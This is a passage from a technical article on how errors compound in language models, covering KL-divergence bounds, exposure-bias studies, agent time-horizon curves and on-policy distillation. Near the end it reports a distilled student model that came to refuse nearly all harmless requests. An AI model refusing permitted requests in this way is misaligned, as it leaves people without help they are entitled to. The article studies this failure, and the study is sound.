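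The theorems support LeCun's concern to some extent. The guarantees for behavior cloning apply when the learner faces the same mix of starting situations as in the recordings, and they don't cover a prompt from outside that mix. However, they don't show that a model must fail on such a prompt. A model that has learned a general rule can apply it to a prompt unlike any it has seen, so the size of the long tail has to be measured.

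LeCun also objected that a model does the same amount of computation for every token, however hard the question, and doesn't plan an answer before writing it. Letting a model write out its reasoning partly answers this objection, because it can then use more tokens, and therefore more computation, on a harder question. In remarks published by Brown University (2026), LeCun based his case on *world models*, which predict the result of an imagined action and so allow a system to plan.

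### Applying the theorems to text

Anyone who bases the argument on Ross and Bagnell's theorem instead of LeCun's formula would still have to show that a language model's mistakes do as much lasting damage as the missed turn, because that example shows only that *some* problem attains the quadratic bound.

The theorem's error rate is also unsuitable for text. Foster and colleagues trace the quadratic bound to an analysis that scores each action as right or wrong. Even a perfect copy of a writer would often score as wrong, so T²ε can exceed T, the maximum cost, within a few tokens.

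Log loss avoids this problem because it compares probabilities. Let P be the source's distribution over texts of T tokens and Q the model's. The probability of a text is the product of its token probabilities, so the logarithm of P/Q is a sum with one term per token. Averaging over texts from the source gives the chain rule for the KL divergence:

KL(P, Q) = Σₜ E[KL(Pₜ, Qₜ)].

Here Pₜ and Qₜ are the two distributions for the next token after the same prefix, and the average is over prefixes that the *source* wrote. Each term is the model's extra log loss at that position under teacher forcing. A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, then limits the total variation distance between the two distributions over whole texts:

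TV(P, Q) ≤ √(KL(P, Q)/2).

Suppose the extra log loss is 0.001 nats (natural-log units) per token. Over 100 tokens, the KL divergence is 0.1 and the distance is at most 0.22. Over 1,000 tokens, the divergence is 1 and the distance is at most 0.71. From 2,000 tokens on, the bound is at least 1, so it gives no information.

This limit applies even when the model generates from its own output, although the loss is computed only on true prefixes. If the source answers a certain kind of question correctly in 95 percent of 100-token texts, the model does so in at least 73 percent. Adding up the total variation distances for each token would give a much weaker result. Each could be as large as 0.022, so 100 of them could add up to 2.2, more than the largest possible distance.

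If the source is always correct, there is a sharper bound. The model's chance of a correct answer is then at least

e^(−KL(P, Q)),

where e is the base of natural logarithms. At 0.001 nats per token, this is 90 percent for 100 tokens, 37 percent for 1,000 and 0.005 percent for 10,000. These are the same numbers as LeCun's, but here they are the *lowest* possible success rates. A model reaches them only if it spends its entire extra log loss on leaving the set of correct answers. Any part that comes from harmless differences, such as a slight preference for one synonym over another, makes the true success rate higher.

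Razied overlooks such differences in a second argument in the LessWrong discussion. Because per-token divergences add up, Razied argues, long texts from a model become exponentially less probable under the distribution of human text than typical human texts of the same length. One step of the derivation is doubtful because it requires a model's output to always be less predictable than human text, and at a low temperature the output can be more predictable.

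Even if the conclusion holds, an improbable text isn't necessarily a bad one. Given enough pages, a statistician could distinguish two good authors by their use of commas, and each author's pages would be improbable under a model of the other. The post's author replies similarly that a model's text has to make sense but doesn't have to match what a human would have written. Later in the thread, a participant who appears to be Razied says they have become less convinced that language models are doomed.

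### When training itself fails

All these bounds on success require the model to predict well on true prefixes. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that teacher forcing sometimes prevents a model from learning to do so. They consider this more serious than errors that build up during generation, because a program that checks output and backtracks can still get a correct answer from a model that predicts well on true prefixes.

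The test is a simple puzzle in which several separate paths lead out from a starting point, and one of them ends at the goal. The prompt lists all the connections in random order and names the start and the goal. The model has to write the points along the path to the goal in order.

Under teacher forcing, nearly every point is easy to predict, because the model sees the true previous point and only has to look up the connection that leads on from it. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the *Clever Hans cheat*, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's unintentional cues. The first point after the start is harder, because choosing it requires knowing which path reaches the goal. Once the model has learned the cheat, it can learn to find the path only from predicting that first point. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove that learning from so little feedback can take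 time exponential in the length of the path, under certain assumptions about how the learner searches for a solution.

They trained three models on up to 200,000 of these puzzles: a small transformer, the older language model GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, which has a different architecture. The models learned to reproduce the training answers perfectly. On new puzzles of the same shape with d paths, they were right about one time in d, which is no better than picking a path at random. When the researchers supplied a random first point, the models almost always followed its path correctly to the end, even if that path was the wrong one.

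Two changes to the training confirmed the explanation. Hiding the true earlier points removed the shortcut and allowed some models to solve the easier puzzles. Asking for the path in reverse worked much better, even for models trained from scratch, because each point on the way back from the goal has only one predecessor.

As with the driver who misses the turn, all the errors occur at the first decision. With ten paths of 100 points each, a model that guesses the first point and gets the rest right has an average error rate of 0.009 on true prefixes. LeCun's formula would give it a 40 percent chance of success, but the true chance is 10 percent. This doesn't contradict the log-loss guarantee, because the model's loss on the first point of a new puzzle stays at or above log 10 (about 2.3 nats).

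Bachmann and Nagarajan write that no checking program can recover a plan the model never learned, but this is too strong for their own puzzle. There the model picks one of d paths at random and follows it correctly, so with a checker that rejects wrong endings, it would need only about d attempts. But a task with ten such choices in a row, five options each and no check before the end, would take almost ten million attempts.

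The failure also depends on what the training text contains. In the puzzle, the model has to write the first point before anything else. If the training answers first worked backwards from the goal and then gave the path, the model could learn each step by looking up one connection.

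## What has been measured in language models

LeCun's formula takes an error rate as given and assumes the model never recovers. Whether errors compound in practice depends on how much a model's error rate rises when it continues its own output, and on how often it repairs a mistake. Researchers have measured both directly, mostly in small models and on simple tasks. On long practical tasks, they usually know only whether the whole task succeeded, and that result is much harder to interpret.

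### Error after true and self-generated prefixes

The direct test is to compare a model's error after true prefixes with its error after its own. Arora and colleagues express the difference as a percentage. Let ε be the model's average extra log loss per token, relative to the expert's, on prefixes the expert wrote. Let R be its total extra log loss over T tokens when the model wrote the prefixes itself. The *excess accumulated error* is

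100 × (R − Tε)/(Tε).

With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, Tε is 0.1. If R is also 0.1, the model predicts as well after its own text as after the expert's, and the excess is zero. If R is 0.16, the excess is 60 percent. At the quadratic bound, T²ε, R would be 10 and the excess would be 9,900 percent.

Calculating R requires an expert that can continue any text, even garbled text. Arora and colleagues used a stand-in, a copy of GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles, and compared the original 117-million-parameter GPT-2 with it. The model continued 20,000 openings of 50 tokens each, up to a length of 512 tokens.

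| How the model chose each token | Excess accumulated error |
|---|---|
| Beam search (looks for the most probable continuation as a whole) | 70% |
| Always the most likely token | 61% |
| Sampling from the model's own probabilities | 39% |
| Sampling at temperature 1.2 | 25% |

The excess grew almost in proportion to the length of the text, so Arora and colleagues describe the growth of total error as near-quadratic. But an excess of 70 percent is far below the worst case, which is about 50,000 percent for 500 tokens.

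All four rows come from the same trained model, so they all have the same loss on true prefixes. Perplexity, the standard test score for language models, depends only on that loss and therefore can't distinguish between them. Across text lengths, the logarithm of perplexity had a correlation of 0.9997 with the error on true prefixes, but only 0.40 with the error per token on the model's own text.

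The sampling row with 39 percent is the fairest test of the theory. A model that always picks the most likely token follows a different policy from the one whose log loss is ε, and that rule causes some of its errors. In one example, it repeated the same sentence about a naval blockade over and over. The stand-in expert is another weakness because it is itself a GPT-2. It probably shares some of the model's flaws, and its probabilities after a garbled prefix may not match what a person would write next.

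Bengio and colleagues in 2015 and Ranzato and colleagues in 2016 drew attention to exposure bias, the mismatch between training and generation, and others later blamed it for repetitive and incoherent text. In 2019, Yifan Xu and colleagues and Wen Zhang and colleagues reported evidence that exposure bias was harmful, while Tianxing He and colleagues found that language models largely recover from flawed prefixes on their own. In 2020, Wang and Sennrich linked exposure bias to made-up content in machine translation. According to Arora and colleagues, these studies lacked a precise definition of what they were measuring.

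The gap can be larger in other kinds of token sequence. In *Autoregressive Speech Enhancement via Acoustic Tokens*, Della Libera, Subakan and Ravanelli (2025) trained models to turn noisy speech into clean speech, one set of audio tokens at a time, then transcribed the output automatically to measure its word error rate. With one common type of audio token, the rate was 18 percent when the model received the true earlier tokens and 37.5 percent when it used its own. With another type, the rates were 27 and 56 percent. For tokens that mainly encode linguistic content, the gap was smaller, with rates of 21 and 28 percent.

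Della Libera and colleagues point out that the models with the larger gaps predict several tokens at once for each moment of sound. If each of four tokens independently has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, about 4 percent of moments contain an error. Some of the gap may be unavoidable, as in the loose lamp example, because the true earlier tokens contain information about the clean recording that the noisy one has lost. But turning off teacher forcing for the last five passes through the training data cut the 37.5 percent to 24 percent, so the training method accounts for much of the gap.

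Bismuth, Mohl and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Post-Training of Foundation Models for High-Frequency Trading*, measured how error grows with position. Their model generates the stream of orders and cancellations for Google's stock, using 26 tokens per message. The divergence between generated and real messages was 3.1 times as large in the last 25 of 500 messages as in the first 25. If it had grown in proportion to position, as the chance of a wrong label does early in Kääriäinen's chain, it would have been about 38 times as large. More pretraining did not slow the growth. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Next-Token Alignment*, report a similar widening gap in small image-and-text models that learned from a larger one.

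### Keeping a running total

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, designed a task that requires no planning or recall of facts from training. The prompt contains a dictionary that maps five-letter words to integers between −99 and 99. At each turn the model receives one word, looks up its number and reports the new running total.

The tests covered four Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and three Gemma3 models with 4 to 27 billion, all answering without written reasoning. Every model except the two smallest was almost perfect on the first turn. But the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

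Under the assumptions of LeCun's formula, a model with a constant accuracy of p per step would complete half of all runs of length

T = ln(0.5)/ln(p).

This gives 69 steps for an accuracy of 99 percent and 693 steps for 99.9 percent. An improvement that looks negligible on a test of single steps therefore makes the achievable length ten times as great, which is the "illusion" in the paper's title. A length of 15 steps corresponds to a constant accuracy of 95.5 percent, so a model that is almost perfect at the start but reaches only 15 steps must have become less accurate along the way.

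Sinha and colleagues confirmed this by measuring *turn accuracy*, which counts a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its own previous total, even if that total was already wrong. In Kääriäinen's chain, old mistakes make later labels wrong, but the rate of new mistakes stays constant. Turn accuracy excludes inherited errors, and it still declined, so the models were making new mistakes more often as the task went on.

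Either the growing length of the conversation or the errors in it could explain this. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at the start even when the history was entirely correct, so length alone did some harm. It fell further as they added more errors, an effect they call *self-conditioning*.

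Larger models stayed accurate over more turns. Given a correct history, models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, had nearly perfect accuracy at turn 100. But their accuracy also fell as the share of errors planted in the history rose, so increasing model size did not eliminate self-conditioning.

Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of wrong sums is likely to continue with another. If so, the model errs because it recognizes and continues a pattern, unlike the driver in the missed-turn example, who errs because the wrong road is unfamiliar.

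Thinking before answering removed the effect. With thinking mode on, Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of only wrong answers as after a correct one. Prompting ordinary models to write out their steps did not remove the effect. Reinforcement learning may have trained the thinking models to produce correct answers rather than likely continuations. Another possible explanation is that their earlier reasoning is deleted from the conversation after each turn, and their new reasoning did not refer back to previous answers. A separate test gives this second explanation some support, since ordinary models stayed accurate for longer when their context held only the most recent turns. Dropping older turns works for a running total but would fail on a task that needs older information.

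Asking the Gemma3 models to check their previous total before each new step helped at first, but the extra text soon filled the context window. The thinking models hardly benefited from checking, and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while doing it.

Written reasoning also increased the number of additions a model could do in a single answer. Without it, no model managed more than six with 80 percent reliability. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If the error rate is constant, GPT-5's result corresponds to one mistake in about 9,750 steps. All these models date from 2025 or earlier and have much stronger successors.

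### Planted mistakes in later models

*Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on problems that the model appeared to have already answered wrongly earlier in the conversation. This lowered accuracy on geometry problems by 37 percent on average. On programming problems, five earlier wrong answers lowered it by 36 percent. Gemini's accuracy on the geometry problems also fell, even though it could think before answering.

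So thinking does not protect a model in every setting, perhaps because of what the history contains. In the running-total task, an earlier wrong total gives the model no reason to look up the next number incorrectly. Here the history contains an answer to the question the model has to solve, and the model may treat that answer as evidence. Seven smaller models tested on hard multiple-choice questions mostly copied the planted answer. After ten repetitions, it made up 75 to 99 percent of their wrong choices, compared with the one third expected from random guessing among the three wrong options.

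Telling a model that an action failed can make it more likely to repeat that action. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) measured how likely small models were to repeat an action they had just seen fail. In a code-repair test, the probability for a model with 360 million parameters rose from 0.09 before the failure to 0.86 after it.

Results are better when the error comes in the middle of a chain of reasoning. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) took questions a model had answered correctly, changed one step of its written reasoning to a wrong one, and made the model continue from there. The model openly corrected the error in 27 percent of cases and reached the right answer without mentioning the error in another 45 percent. The error led to a wrong answer in the remaining 28 percent, or in 43 percent under a cruder scoring rule.

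These figures contradict the premise that a departure is permanent, but they come from questions the model could already solve. The 45 percent may not be recoveries, because a model that gets the right answer despite a wrong step may never have relied on that step.

### Mistakes and repairs in agent runs

An *agent* is a model that works through a task over many steps, using tools such as a search function or a command line. Its mistakes arise naturally, so researchers have to find them by reading the runs. In *ReflectPO* (2026), a stronger model checked Qwen3-8B's runs on two tests of tool use. Between 79 and 96 percent of runs contained at least one error. Later steps repaired about 19 percent of the faulty steps, and only about 14 percent of the runs with errors had every error repaired by the end.

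*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) uses human labels of the first mistake in agent runs of 20 to 200 steps in software engineering, computer use and science. The first mistake generally determined the run's outcome. The benchmark is built around failures, so it provides little evidence about how often an agent makes a mistake, fixes it and succeeds.

In long data-analysis sessions, many failures come from errors carried over from earlier turns. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) found that problems specific to long sessions caused 52 percent of GPT-5.4's failures and a larger share of other models' failures. The most common of these problems was a turn that was correct in itself but started from a wrong earlier result. Recomputing that result would help in such cases, but improving the work in the current turn would not.

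The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) concludes that models do not reliably correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. In a comparison it describes, GPT-3.5 got 66 percent of problems right and corrected 27 percent of its errors. The strongest model got 94 percent right but corrected only 17 percent of its errors, perhaps because they were harder to spot. Even so, if neither model spoiled any correct answers, about 5 percent of the strongest model's answers would remain wrong after correction, compared with about 25 percent of GPT-3.5's.

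### How success falls with task length

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures an agent's *time horizon*, which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks on which the agent has a 50% success rate. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) contrasts this measure with experiments like the running total, which estimate the chance of failure at each trivial step.

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord proposed a model that links an agent's success rate to task length. The model assumes a constant *hazard*, meaning that an agent that hasn't yet failed always has the same chance of failing in the next minute of work. Its success rate then declines exponentially with task length, and its time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, is a half-life. An agent with a one-hour horizon would succeed on a quarter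 of two-hour tasks and on 80 percent of tasks about a third as long as its horizon.

In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew this hypothesis. A new analysis had fitted METR's data with a more flexible curve,

success rate = 0.5^((t/h)ᵏ),

where t is the length of the task and h the time horizon. A value of k = 1 gives a constant hazard, and a lower k gives one that falls as the task goes on. The estimates were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people.

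*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* instead treats a task's length as a difficulty rating, like an opponent's strength in chess, with no accumulation of risk. In its simplest form, the success rate is h/(h + t), where h is the horizon and t is the task's length. The table compares the four curves for a horizon of one hour.

| Curve | 6 minutes | 1 hour | 4 hours | 10 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
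| Constant hazard (k = 1) | 93% | 50% | 6% | 0.1% |
| Falling hazard, AI agents (k = 0.6) | 84% | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| Falling hazard, people (k = 0.37) | 74% | 50% | 31% | 20% |
| Length as difficulty | 91% | 50% | 20% | 9% |

The falling-hazard curve for AI agents and METR's difficulty curve give the same success rate for four-hour tasks, although only the first describes a chain of risks. They differ much more at high reliability. Ord notes that the task length at which agents succeed 99 percent of the time is 20 times shorter on the falling-hazard curve than on METR's, and that the data can't determine which curve is right.

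Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that differences between tasks can make the hazard seem to fall in such curves even when it is constant on each task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 15 minutes on half of all tasks and 16 hours on the other half. It succeeds on 51 percent of one-hour tasks and 42 percent of four-hour tasks. A single constant hazard that fitted the one-hour figure would give only 7 percent at four hours. The hazard seems to fall because, by four hours, almost all the successes come from the easier half.

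Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether the hazard changes during a task. If the hazard is constant, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task, and in the example both probabilities are 46 percent. If the hazard rises during a task, two short runs are more likely to both succeed than one long run is to succeed, and if it falls, they are less likely to.

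Zhao applied this test to METR's public data and found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model. In the older of two data releases, the results suggested a rising hazard for the five leading models. In the newer release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. Even the clearer results could arise because human time is only a loose measure of how hard a task is for an AI. Checking this would require testing agents on the same task at several lengths.

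Zhao also cites Nguyen and Fithian's finding that repeated runs of an agent on the same task tend to have the same outcome. When METR ran an agent several times on one task, the runs all succeeded or all failed in 83 percent of cases, compared with about 60 percent if outcomes were independent. Success therefore depends largely on whether the agent can do that particular task, and less on whether it happens to slip.

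### Long runs with automatic checks

Some very long runs succeed. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026), a language model carried out MD5, a procedure that reduces a file to a short fingerprint, through a chain of 196 tool calls. Each call depends on the earlier ones, and a mistake in any call almost always ruins the result. If mistakes are not repaired, even a 50 percent chance of success requires 99.65 percent accuracy per call.

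The system repeated each piece of arithmetic several times and took the most common answer. If a single attempt is right 99 percent of the time, a chain of 196 steps succeeds 14 percent of the time. With a vote among three independent attempts at every step, the chain succeeds 94 percent of the time. Voting at every step stops an error before it affects later steps, but it helps much less if the attempts tend to make the same mistake.

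Stronger checks exist for software. If a model translates a working program of 500,000 lines from one programming language to another, a compiler rejects many kinds of faulty code, and tests can compare the new program's behavior with the old one's.

At ten tokens per line, the new code would be about 5 million tokens long. The model would need an error rate of about one in 7 million tokens to have an even chance of writing that much without a harmful mistake. At one in 1,000, it would make about 5,000 mistakes. If the new program worked, the model most likely made many errors, and it or the checks caught enough of them. In theory this can work at any length, because Majumdar proved that a perfect checker can limit accumulated error by examining and repairing the output at intervals.

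A translation like this is also easier than its length suggests, because the original program specifies what each part has to do. For every file, the model can return to correct, human-written input instead of building only on its own output, much as each letter in the handwriting task came with its own image. The model would have no such reference when writing a new program of the same size.

A successful code translation would not show how quickly errors build up when a model writes without outside checks, because the finished code doesn't record how many mistakes the checks removed. People are also more likely to write about projects that worked. To measure the underlying error rate, someone would have to log every mistake before the compiler or a test caught it, and then see how often the model would have fixed those mistakes alone.

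## Training language models on their own outputs

Compilers and tests catch a model's mistakes only after it has made them. Training can instead expose a model to its own mistakes, as DAgger does. For text, DAgger would need an expert to continue whatever the model has written, and a collection of recorded text can't provide those continuations.

### Scheduled sampling

Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015), in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, tried to train models to handle their own outputs using only recorded text. Before each prediction, their method randomly chooses whether to give the model the true previous token or one the model generated. Training begins with true tokens and gradually shifts toward the model's own. The target is always the next token in the recorded text.

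On an image-captioning test, this raised a score for overlap with human captions from 28.8 to 30.6, and the method was part of the winning entry in a 2015 captioning competition. Replacing some of the true tokens with random words also raised the score slightly, to 29.2. A model given only its own tokens as input from the start of training scored 11.2.

Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, proved that scheduled sampling can teach the wrong probabilities even with unlimited data. The proof uses sequences of two symbols. Suppose the training text consists of "New York" and "Los Angeles", equally often. When the text is "Los Angeles" but the model's own first word is "New", the model is trained to predict "Angeles" after "New". A model that sees its own first word half the time learns to follow "New" with "York" 75 percent of the time and with "Angeles" 25 percent of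 the time. A model that always sees its own first word learns to ignore it. Teacher forcing would teach both names correctly. Huszár suspected that the captioning model did well because its training stopped before it reached this outcome.

The problem doesn't arise in part-of-speech tagging, where the recorded label is always the right answer. For text, the learner needs a target for what should follow "New". Huszár suggested a better objective, now usually called reverse KL, but it requires the probability of the model's own text under the source. Recorded samples don't provide that probability, but a teacher model can calculate it.

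### How on-policy distillation works

Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, treated distillation as imitation learning with an expert that is always available. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The student writes an answer to a prompt.
2. The teacher reads the answer and, at each position, gives its own probabilities for the next token after the student's text so far.
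3. A loss measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's at each position.
4. An update to the student's weights reduces the loss, and the updated student writes the next answers.

The teacher can process a finished answer in one pass, which is much faster than writing one. The student usually starts with some supervised training, so that its text is good enough for the teacher's probabilities to be useful.

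The loss is usually a KL divergence in one of two directions. If P(v) and Q(v) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token v, then

forward KL = Σᵥ P(v) log(P(v)/Q(v)),

reverse KL = Σᵥ Q(v) log(Q(v)/P(v)).

Ordinary training on text by the teacher minimizes forward KL. The table compares the two for a vocabulary of two tokens, A and B.

| Teacher's probabilities (A, B) | Student's probabilities (A, B) | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
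|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.99, 0.01 | 1.61 | 0.64 |
| 0.99, 0.01 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.64 | 1.61 |

Forward KL is larger in the first row, where the student rarely produces a token that the teacher often produces, and reverse KL is larger in the second, where the student often produces a token that the teacher rarely does.

Many systems estimate reverse KL from only the token the student sampled. In the second row, if the student samples B, that token scores log(0.01/0.5) = −3.9, and the update makes B less likely.

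### Where the match with DAgger fails

In on-policy distillation, the student corresponds to DAgger's learner, the teacher to its expert, and the text so far to the state the expert labels. DAgger keeps the data from all earlier rounds, whereas on-policy distillation usually trains only on recent text.

A more important difference is that DAgger's expert names the right action, while a teacher model gives probabilities for the next token. These probabilities contain more information than a single action, but they may not include a correction. *On-Policy Distillation*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in October 2025, gives an example in which the student treats a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic and doesn't account for the ice melting. The teacher's probabilities penalize the tokens that start the wrong approach, but not the wrong final answer,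 because it follows predictably from the text before it. The student can learn from this to avoid the wrong approach, but not how to recover after taking it.

The teacher may also do badly on the student's text, which can be unlike anything the teacher would write. In that case, u in DAgger's uTε′ bound is large.

### Comparisons with supervised fine-tuning

Agarwal and colleagues tested on-policy distillation on summarization, translation and grade-school arithmetic. The teacher was a T5 model with about 3 billion parameters, and the students had between 77 million and 800 million. On average, on-policy distillation improved the students 2.1 times as much as standard distillation did in summarization, 1.7 times in translation and 1.9 times in arithmetic. For summarization and arithmetic, both methods used the same loss, forward KL, so a different loss can't explain those gains.

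Thinking Machines Lab reported that on-policy distillation greatly reduced the compute needed for harder math. After fine-tuning on a larger model's answers to 400,000 prompts, a model with 8 billion parameters scored 60 percent on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation then raised the score to 70 percent. The company estimated from the earlier trend that fine-tuning alone would need 2 million prompts and 9 to 30 times as much compute to reach that score. That estimate is an extrapolation, and the fine-tuning answers came from a different teacher, so the reduction may not be due to training on the student's own text.

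Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, distilled Llama models with 8 billion parameters into students with 1 billion, on medical, scientific and arithmetic questions. They independently varied whether the student or the teacher wrote the training text, the direction of the KL divergence, and the learning rate, with three runs per setting. The best average accuracy was 72 percent with the student's text and 73 percent with the teacher's. The direction of the KL divergence mattered more. Forward KL gave 71 to 73 percent in every setting, while reverse KL gave 35 to 72 percent and worked better on the student's text.

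After learning to make a target from three numbers, students trained on their own text did score 10 to 15 percent higher on harder problems with four numbers. This advantage did not reliably last through later reinforcement learning.

The teachers' answers averaged about 94 to 135 tokens across the three tasks, which leaves little room for errors to compound. Piskorz and colleagues also tried math problems with answers averaging 622 tokens. On these problems, on-policy distillation with reverse KL did best, but they ran each setting only once.

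*Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) compares training methods using math answers that could run past 8,000 tokens. The teacher was a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, and the table gives students' average scores on six benchmarks, over three runs per method.

| Training | Student with 0.6 billion parameters | Student with 1.7 billion parameters |
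|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 16.4 | 34.1 |
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's solutions | 23.8 | 46.7 |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | 21.1 | 45.4 |
| On-policy distillation | 34.8 | 50.1 |

On-policy distillation did best for both students, but it also used a different loss from fine-tuning. *Do As I Do, Not As I Say* (2026) points out that fine-tuning often uses only the teacher's correct solutions, while on-policy distillation passes on everything the teacher does, which can also affect such comparisons.

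*Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoided both problems by studying a search system instead of a model that writes. The system finds the documents needed to answer a question one at a time, and each search depends on the documents it has already found. The study changed only the situations used in training. As in DAgger, the right action is always available, because the training data list the documents the system should find.

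With standard training, the system found a missing document in 67 percent of cases when its earlier finds were all correct, and in 28 percent when they included a wrong one. Much of this gap arose because mistakes are more common on hard questions. Deleting the wrong documents from the same searches raised the success rate by about 11 percentage points. When Qiu and colleagues also trained the system on situations it had reached itself, its success rate after correct finds stayed about the same, but it recovered from mistakes far more often. Training with wrong documents planted at random gave about half of this improvement. The rest required collecting new situations as the system changed, much as DAgger does in each round.

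### When the teacher follows the student's mistake

The teacher in the math comparison often failed to recover from the student's mistakes. The researchers cut the student's solutions at several points and had the teacher finish each one 16 times. When the student's solution was correct, the teacher reached the right answer at least 93 percent of the time from every point. On wrong solutions to problems that the teacher could usually solve alone, its success rate fell from 82 percent at the start to 29 percent near the end, so even a perfect copy of the teacher would fail about seven times in ten that late in the solution. The share of attempts that ended in the student's own wrong answer rose from 1 to 35 percent.

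About a third of training tokens came at points where the teacher succeeded less than 20 percent of the time. This resembles the self-conditioning in the running-total experiments.

*Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) describes the teacher as doing steadily worse further into the student's text. But the teacher does well on correct solutions, which suggests that mistakes matter more than length.

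The teacher could still find errors it failed to correct. When it was asked to list the errors in a partial solution, 73 to 81 percent of those it listed were real, even when it rarely reached the right answer from that point. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* uses this ability. The teacher sees the correct answer and writes a critique, and the student rewrites its solution from the last error onward. The student then trains on the rewritten part without seeing the critique, while the teacher scores that part with the critique in view. This raised the average score from 34.8 to 38.9 for the smaller student and from 50.1 to 54.7 for the larger one. The method requires problems with known answers.

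Simpler remedies also helped the larger student. Ignoring the later part of long answers gave 52.6, and letting the teacher write part of the solution gave 53.7. *Step-Level On-Policy Distillation* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has the teacher write a whole step after the student's text, because probabilities for single tokens give only fragments of a correction. *Adaptive Pullback* (Liu, Gan and colleagues, 2026) reduces the weight of passages where the penalties suddenly jump, since the teacher also tends to become less certain there. In its math tests, this raised the average only from 31.8 to between 32.4 and 32.6.

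### Unstable training

A student can also get good scores for bad text. In *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation*, Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026) show a student stuck in a loop, repeating the same words. Once the loop has begun, the teacher also assigns high probability to the repeated tokens, so they receive little penalty. The teacher may also give a low probability to a token that is part of a good word if the two models divide text into tokens differently.

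Fu and colleagues compare the student's and teacher's probabilities for the teacher's most likely tokens at each position, instead of relying on the one token the student wrote. This raised the average score in their math test from 36.4 to 41.7. Just excluding problematic special tokens from the original method raised it to 40.7, so mismatched tokens probably caused much of the original method's lower score.

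In *MiniLLM*, Gu, Dong and colleagues (2023) scored each token by the whole continuation that follows it. They found that students learned to write repeated phrases or nothing at all, even though a token that starts a loop would be partly penalized for it under this scoring. They reduced the problem by mixing some of the teacher's probabilities into the student's when generating text, and by adjusting scores for length. Whole-continuation scores are also noisier. Fu and colleagues show that the worst-case variance of an update grows like T⁴, compared with T² when each token gets only its own score.

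Strauss, Fowl and Razin (2026), in *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?*, explain why the student prefers such text. Whole-continuation scores favor any token after which the student and teacher agree, even if the teacher would rarely choose that token. Suppose a teacher refuses a harmless request 17.5 percent of the time. The student's refusals match the teacher's exactly, but its 100-token answers differ from the teacher's by 0.05 nats per token, or 5 nats in total. Until its answers improve, the student minimizes its loss by refusing with probability

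0.175/(0.175 + 0.825e⁻⁵) = 0.97.

In a real test, a teacher model refused 17.5 percent of harmless requests, and a student trained this way refused nearly 100 percent. Scoring each token separately prevented this increase.

### Errors and skills that are new to the student

On-policy distillation can also pass the teacher's errors to the student. *ErrOPD* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trained teachers to end an eight-item list one item early in about 20 percent of their outputs. Before distillation, the students almost never made this error. After 42 training steps, distillation with forward KL had raised their error rate by 13 to 23 percentage points, while reverse KL had raised it by less than 0.05 points.

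To see why, let p be the student's probability of ending the list early and q the teacher's. The push toward the teacher is proportional to q − p under forward KL, but under reverse KL it is proportional to

p(1 − p)[log(q/(1 − q)) − log(p/(1 − p))].

With p = 0.0007 and q = 0.2, the first expression is about 0.2 and the second about 0.004. The student rarely ends the list early, so reverse KL provides only a weak training signal to change how often it does so. The formulas don't accurately predict how long the error takes to spread.

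Reverse KL only delayed the error. In runs five times as long, three of eight students from one model family learned the error. Students that already made the error in 0.11 percent of outputs reached at least half the teacher's rate within 42 steps. Li and colleagues also found that the usual test, in which the student always picks its most likely token, can miss an inherited error.

The same property makes reverse KL bad for teaching new skills. Strauss and colleagues tried to teach a student model to use programming tools released after it was. Forward KL worked, but reverse KL worked poorly. Jin, Min and colleagues, in *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, found that reverse KL also makes output less varied and gives unstable signals where the teacher is uncertain. To address these problems, they add forward KL.

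### Reinforcement learning on outcomes

The simplest form of reinforcement learning for language models has the model write several answers to a question, checks the final results with a program, and makes the tokens of successful answers more likely. Zhang (2026), in *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation*, notes that this method, like on-policy distillation, trains on the model's own text, but gives much less detailed feedback. If the model makes a mistake and then corrects it, the answer can still earn the full reward, so the model can learn to recover from mistakes without an expert.

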